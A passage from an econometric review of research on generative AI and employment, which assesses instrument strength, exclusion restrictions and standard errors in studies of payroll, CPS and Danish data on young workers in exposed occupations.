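The first-stage F statistics run from 1,302 to 5,554, so the tF correction changes nothing. The OLS and IV estimates are similar, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that inventors' choices don't bias the results. But the design makes similar estimates almost inevitable, whether or not inventors respond to the labour market, because the instrument is so close to the treatment. The IV standard error for average exposure is only 7 percent larger than the OLS one, which by the usual formula means that the instrument reproduces close to 90 percent of the variation in exposure. Both variables are based on the resemblance between tasks and patents, which changes slowly from decade to decade.

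Standard errors are the more serious concern. Liu and colleagues cluster by occupation, which treats carpet makers and sewing-machine operators as independent even though the same textile patents affect both. The ten-year effect of average exposure would stay significant until the correct standard errors were 2.4 times the reported ones. At either horizon, the concentration effect would lose significance if the standard errors were only about 25 percent larger. A shift-share correction could easily increase them by that much, so the finding that workers benefit when technology takes over only a few of their tasks is much less secure than the finding that broad exposure reduces employment.

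Neither effect is clearly different from zero for 1880–1920, when census definitions of occupations were changing and new machines may have complemented skilled work. Exposure of manual tasks is associated with falling employment throughout, while exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment before the computer era and falling employment after the 1960s.

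## Generative AI studies that regress outcomes on exposure directly

Most studies of generative AI and jobs don't use an instrument, because they have no data on adoption. They score occupations for exposure and compare how employment changed in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In symbols, they estimate

$$\Delta y_o = \alpha + \theta E_o + e_o, \qquad \theta = \beta\pi + \gamma$$

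where $\Delta y_o$ is the change in employment in occupation $o$ and $E_o$ is its exposure score. AI use rises by $\pi$ with each unit of exposure, and $\beta$ is the effect of that use. Everything else that links exposure to employment goes into $\gamma$, including unrelated shocks that happened to hit the same occupations.

This regression is a reduced form, so if $\gamma$ is zero, its test of no effect is valid even when exposure is only weakly linked to use. But $\theta$ doesn't measure the effect per unit of adoption. If $\theta$ is −8, each extra percentage point of AI use reduces jobs by 0.5 percent when exposure raises use by 16 points, and by 2 percent when it raises use by only 4.

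The exclusion restriction matters as much here as in any 2SLS study, and it can fail even when AI causes the job losses. For example, an insurer might stop hiring trainees because it expects to automate claims next year, cutting jobs before it uses any AI. The reduced form includes those losses, but dividing it by the first stage would wrongly attribute them to adoption.

### Young workers in American payroll data

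The best-known estimates come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated in August 2026. They use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sort occupations into fifths by the GPT-4 exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs.

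The 13 percent decline in the 2025 version came from a regression that controlled for firm-level shocks, so it isn't comparable with the new figure. In the raw comparison, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has since widened to 19 percent. The firm-level regressions still point to a decline, but their precision varies with the sample, and their estimates changed more than the raw comparison did when Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their occupation codes.

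They also ran a regression across 608 occupations. Employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.6. The correct standard error would have to be 2.5 times as large for the AR test not to reject a zero effect. Allowing for correlated errors within about 90 groups of related occupations makes little difference to the standard error.

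The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients. In the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, the gap between the top and bottom fifths from 2022 to 2024 was −2.2 points (95 percent interval −5.5 to 1.1), compared with −13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources give very similar estimates within professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may explain some of this difference. The survey estimate alone is statistically consistent with no effect for young workers across the whole economy.

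### How well exposure predicts use

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) provide the missing first stage in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They had three language models rate about 99,000 small pieces of work at four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They then compared the resulting occupation scores with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks American workers whether they use generative AI at work. In the 141 occupations with at least 20 respondents, the share using it ranged from 5 to 87 percent in 2025–26.

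| Exposure measure | Correlation with reported use |
| --- | --- |
| Level, machine learning before generative AI | −0.01 |
| Level, chatbots | 0.40 |
| Level, agents | 0.57 |
| Change, from machine learning to agents | 0.71 |
| Change, from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
| Eloundou score | 0.73 |
| Felten language-modelling score | 0.70 |

The change in exposure from machine learning to agents predicts use better than the level of exposure to agents does, because taking the difference removes exposure to older machine learning, which is unrelated to who uses generative AI. The Eloundou and Felten scores are also levels, but they predict use about as well as that change does. Both were designed around language models, so they probably reflect less exposure to older machine learning. Studies that used them haven't lost much relevance by not measuring change.

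When the change in exposure from machine learning to agents is one standard deviation larger, AI use is 15.85 percentage points higher (standard error 1.43), which implies an F-statistic of about 123. The Eloundou score gives an F-statistic of about 121. Exposure therefore looks like a strong instrument for generative AI use, at least without controls.

Controls could lower the F-statistic considerably. University graduates make up 63 percent of workers in the quarter of occupations whose exposure rose most and 11 percent in the quarter where it rose least, so controlling for education removes much of the variation in exposure. The F-statistic is also calculated as if the 141 occupations were independent. About three quarters of the variation in exposure changes is between 22 broad occupational groups, and occupations in the same group may share reasons for adopting AI. If the correct standard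 error were twice as large, the F-statistic would be about 31.

### Dividing a reduced form by a first stage

Dominski and colleagues also estimate a reduced form using the Current Population Survey (CPS). Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by 8.20 log points (standard error 1.92), or roughly 8 percent, for each standard deviation of the exposure change. The same regression for the years just before ChatGPT gives −0.70 log points (standard error 2.06).

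Dividing the two coefficients gives

$$\hat\beta = \frac{-8.20}{15.85} = -0.52$$

An occupation where ten more workers in every hundred use AI therefore lost about 5 percent of its young workers relative to other occupations. If the covariance between the two coefficients is zero, the quadratic for the AR set is

$$243.4\,b^2 + 259.9\,b + 53.1 \le 0$$

and the set runs from −0.79 to −0.28. The Wald interval is almost the same, −0.77 to −0.26, because F is so high.

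This is only an illustration, because the two regressions don't match. The first stage covers workers of all ages in 141 occupations, has no controls, and weights occupations by their number of survey respondents. The reduced form covers workers under 30 in about 415 occupations, controls for the make-up of each occupation's workforce, and weights by employment. If adding the reduced form's controls to the first stage halved its coefficient, the estimated effect would double to −1.03.

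The numerator is also sensitive to the end date. It is −3.18 (2.66) for the three-year change ending in the last quarter of 2025 and −8.16 (2.70) for the one ending a quarter later. Dominski and colleagues put the decline at 3 to 5 percent in the windows ending in 2025, which would make the effect −0.2 to −0.3 per point of use.

For total employment, the first stage and the reduced form at least cover the same age groups. The reduced form is −1.89 (1.45), so the ratio is −0.12 and the AR set, again assuming zero covariance, runs from −0.31 to 0.06. The estimated loss is therefore not significant, but the set includes a loss of 3 percent of jobs for every ten points of AI use.

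A proper AR set needs data on AI use and employment for the same occupations and age group. A researcher could then run the AR test directly on the occupation data, with one set of controls and weights. This would also account for the covariance. The covariance is unlikely to be zero, even when the figures come from two surveys of different people, because an occupation that adopts AI faster than its score predicts may also lose more young workers. The survey of AI use would need many more respondents, since a sample of 20 workers in an occupation might include only four or five under 30.

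### Comparisons across industries and states

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, find gains rather than losses when they compare industries and states with different occupational exposure, using administrative data on nearly all American employers. Makridis writes at interest.co.nz that the data cover 2017 to 2024. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised output by 7 percent. Employment rose by 4 percent where AI probably needs a human to work with it, and did not change significantly where AI can do the task alone. According to ProMarket, most of the extra revenue went to profits.

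The results hold when Johnston and Makridis control for anything that affects a whole state or industry in a given year. The estimates then rely on differences between states in an industry's mix of occupations, such as when one state has insurers' head offices and another has their call centres. These controls rule out many other explanations, including an industry's sensitivity to interest rates, but not a faster recovery of head offices after the pandemic. That possibility matters because the effects begin in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Johnston and Makridis attribute the timing to the arrival of AI tools for businesses.

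A rough first stage raises doubts about the size of the output effect. If one standard deviation of exposure raised AI use by 16 percentage points, as it does across occupations in 2025–26, a 7 percent gain in output would imply 44 percent more output when everyone uses AI than when nobody does. The true first stage was probably much smaller, because fewer people used AI in those years and average exposure varies less between industries than between occupations, and a smaller first stage would make the implied effect even larger. By comparison, Danish workers report average time savings of about 3 percent from chatbots (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025). Output may rise by more than the time saved, because productive firms can also win business from rivals, but a difference this large suggests that exposure reflects something besides AI use.

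*Execution and Evaluation* compares the same occupation across industries, which removes any trend that the occupation has in every industry. It scores each occupation by how much of its work is execution, such as drafting or calculating, rather than judging whether the result is right. It then tests whether execution-heavy occupations shrank more in sectors where more firms already used AI in 2017. That early use is a relevant predictor because its correlation with the share of firms using AI in 2025–26 is 0.89.

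Between 2022 and 2025, an occupation one standard deviation more execution-heavy grew 0.50 percent a year more slowly in a sector with one standard deviation more AI use (p = 0.011). The estimate for 2016–2019 is −0.60, though imprecise, so the pattern may predate generative AI. The AI coefficient turns positive (0.66, p = 0.295) when the regression includes cloud computing and specialised software. A finer comparison of 198 industries, based on how many AI specialists each employed in 2016, gives an estimate of −0.07 (0.13).

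The paper also finds that white-collar occupations with high Eloundou scores were growing more slowly well before ChatGPT. The annual slope was −0.056 in 2016–2019, −0.035 in the pandemic years of 2019–2022, and −0.089 in 2022–2025. The 2022–2025 slope differs significantly from the 2019–2022 slope but not from the 2016–2019 slope. A study that uses only 2019–2022 as its baseline will therefore overstate how unusual the recent change is.

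### The dispute over rival causes

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists other ways exposed occupations may differ, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. The table shows how the two main estimates for young workers change with controls for some rival explanations. The payroll figures compare the most and least exposed fifths, in percentage points. The CPS figures are in log points per standard deviation of the exposure change.

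| Specification | Payroll data, ages 22–25 | CPS, under 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | −17.9 (3.6) | −8.20 (1.92) |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 (4.1) | |
| Without computer and mathematical occupations | | −8.45 (2.00) |
| Industry mix | | −6.57 (2.18) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −4.70 (2.79) |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | Already in main estimate |
| Interest rates, remote work and graduates | −8.0 (5.7) | |

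Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that higher interest rates did not cause the gap. They say that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates, because the most sensitive occupations include construction jobs, and that controlling for sensitivity leaves the gap unchanged. Their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work. The timing is a better argument, because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and started to fall.

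**The end of the hiring boom.** During the pandemic, employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed occupations, by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of the boom explains only the first 13 points of the fall, which had occurred by November 2022. For an overshooting correction to explain the rest, it would have had to continue for more than three years.

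The technology slump is an even weaker explanation. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the payroll estimate, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Dominski and colleagues calculate that computer and mathematical occupations contribute 2 percent of their estimate for young workers, compared with 42 percent for office and administrative support. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter.

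Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Beginners may be harder to train when they work from home, and jobs that can be done from home are often ones AI can help with. Dominski and colleagues cite a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the AI coefficient falls to about zero after controlling for remote work. In the payroll data, most of the gap remains. In the CPS, the estimate is −7.60 (1.99) after controlling for the change in remote work, but adding the initial level of remote work shrinks it to −4.70, and the AR test no longer rejects zero at the 5 percent level.

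Dominski and colleagues note that firms may change their remote-work policies because of AI, so controlling for those changes could hide part of AI's effect. But most of the reduction in the estimate comes from controlling for the initial level of remote work, measured in early 2023, before AI could have changed it much. At least half of the estimate remains after all their remote-work controls, so remote work may explain a good part of the decline, but not all of it.

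Controlling for the share of graduates halves the payroll estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that AI is best at knowledge taught in formal education, so the control may remove part of AI's effect along with the effect of any separate slump in the graduate job market. They treat the estimates with and without this control as a range. With all three controls, the 95 percent interval runs from about −19 to 3, which includes both zero and the original estimate.

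The CPS results make a graduate slump less convincing as an explanation. They control for education, and the decline is 9.80 log points (2.58) among young workers without a degree, compared with an insignificant 2.87 (3.46) among young graduates.

### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

Another check on the exclusion restriction is whether jobs disappeared at the firms that adopted AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. All the workers are in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, customer support and software development, so a shock that hits exposed occupations equally can't explain differences between adopters and non-adopters.

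Humlum and Vestergaard compare changes among adopters and non-adopters through December 2024. They find no effect on earnings or hours at the worker or workplace level, and rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Their 2025 version treated employer policies as quasi-experimental variation, which makes employer policy the instrument, and ruled out effects above 1 percent. The survey shows the first stage. About 40 percent of workers have used a chatbot at work when their employer does nothing to promote it, compared with 93 percent when the employer encourages use and provides both a chatbot and training. Daily use rises from about 7 to 28 percent.

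The bound is looser per user than per workplace. If a difference of more than 2 percent between these two kinds of workplace can be ruled out, the effect of ever using a chatbot is at most 2/0.53, or about 4 percent, and the effect of daily use is at most 2/0.21, or about 10 percent. A direct comparison of daily users with non-users also shows no effect, but people choose whether to use a chatbot every day. Employer policy has its own exclusion problem, because training could raise pay even if workers never open the chatbot, and firms that invest in AI may have been growing faster anyway.

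The employment results are the most relevant to the American debate. Humlum and Vestergaard find the same decline in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, but firms that adopted chatbots are not driving it. If exposure reduced employment only through the employer's own adoption, the decline should be concentrated in those firms. Either something other than AI is reducing junior hiring in exposed occupations, or AI also affects firms that haven't adopted it, for example because they expect to adopt it soon or are losing business to rivals that have.

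Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that comparisons by adoption also have problems, including firms' reasons for adopting and errors in measuring adoption. In Denmark, many workers at firms with no AI policy use chatbots anyway, which blurs the contrast with firms that have one. The Danish data also end in 2024, but the decline in the CPS is largest in 2026.

The American evidence on adoption is less direct. Brynjolfsson and colleagues group states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This pattern is consistent with an effect of adoption, but heavy-use states may also have more technology firms and more remote work. ADP's data don't identify individual firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't link the data to records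 of which firms adopted AI.
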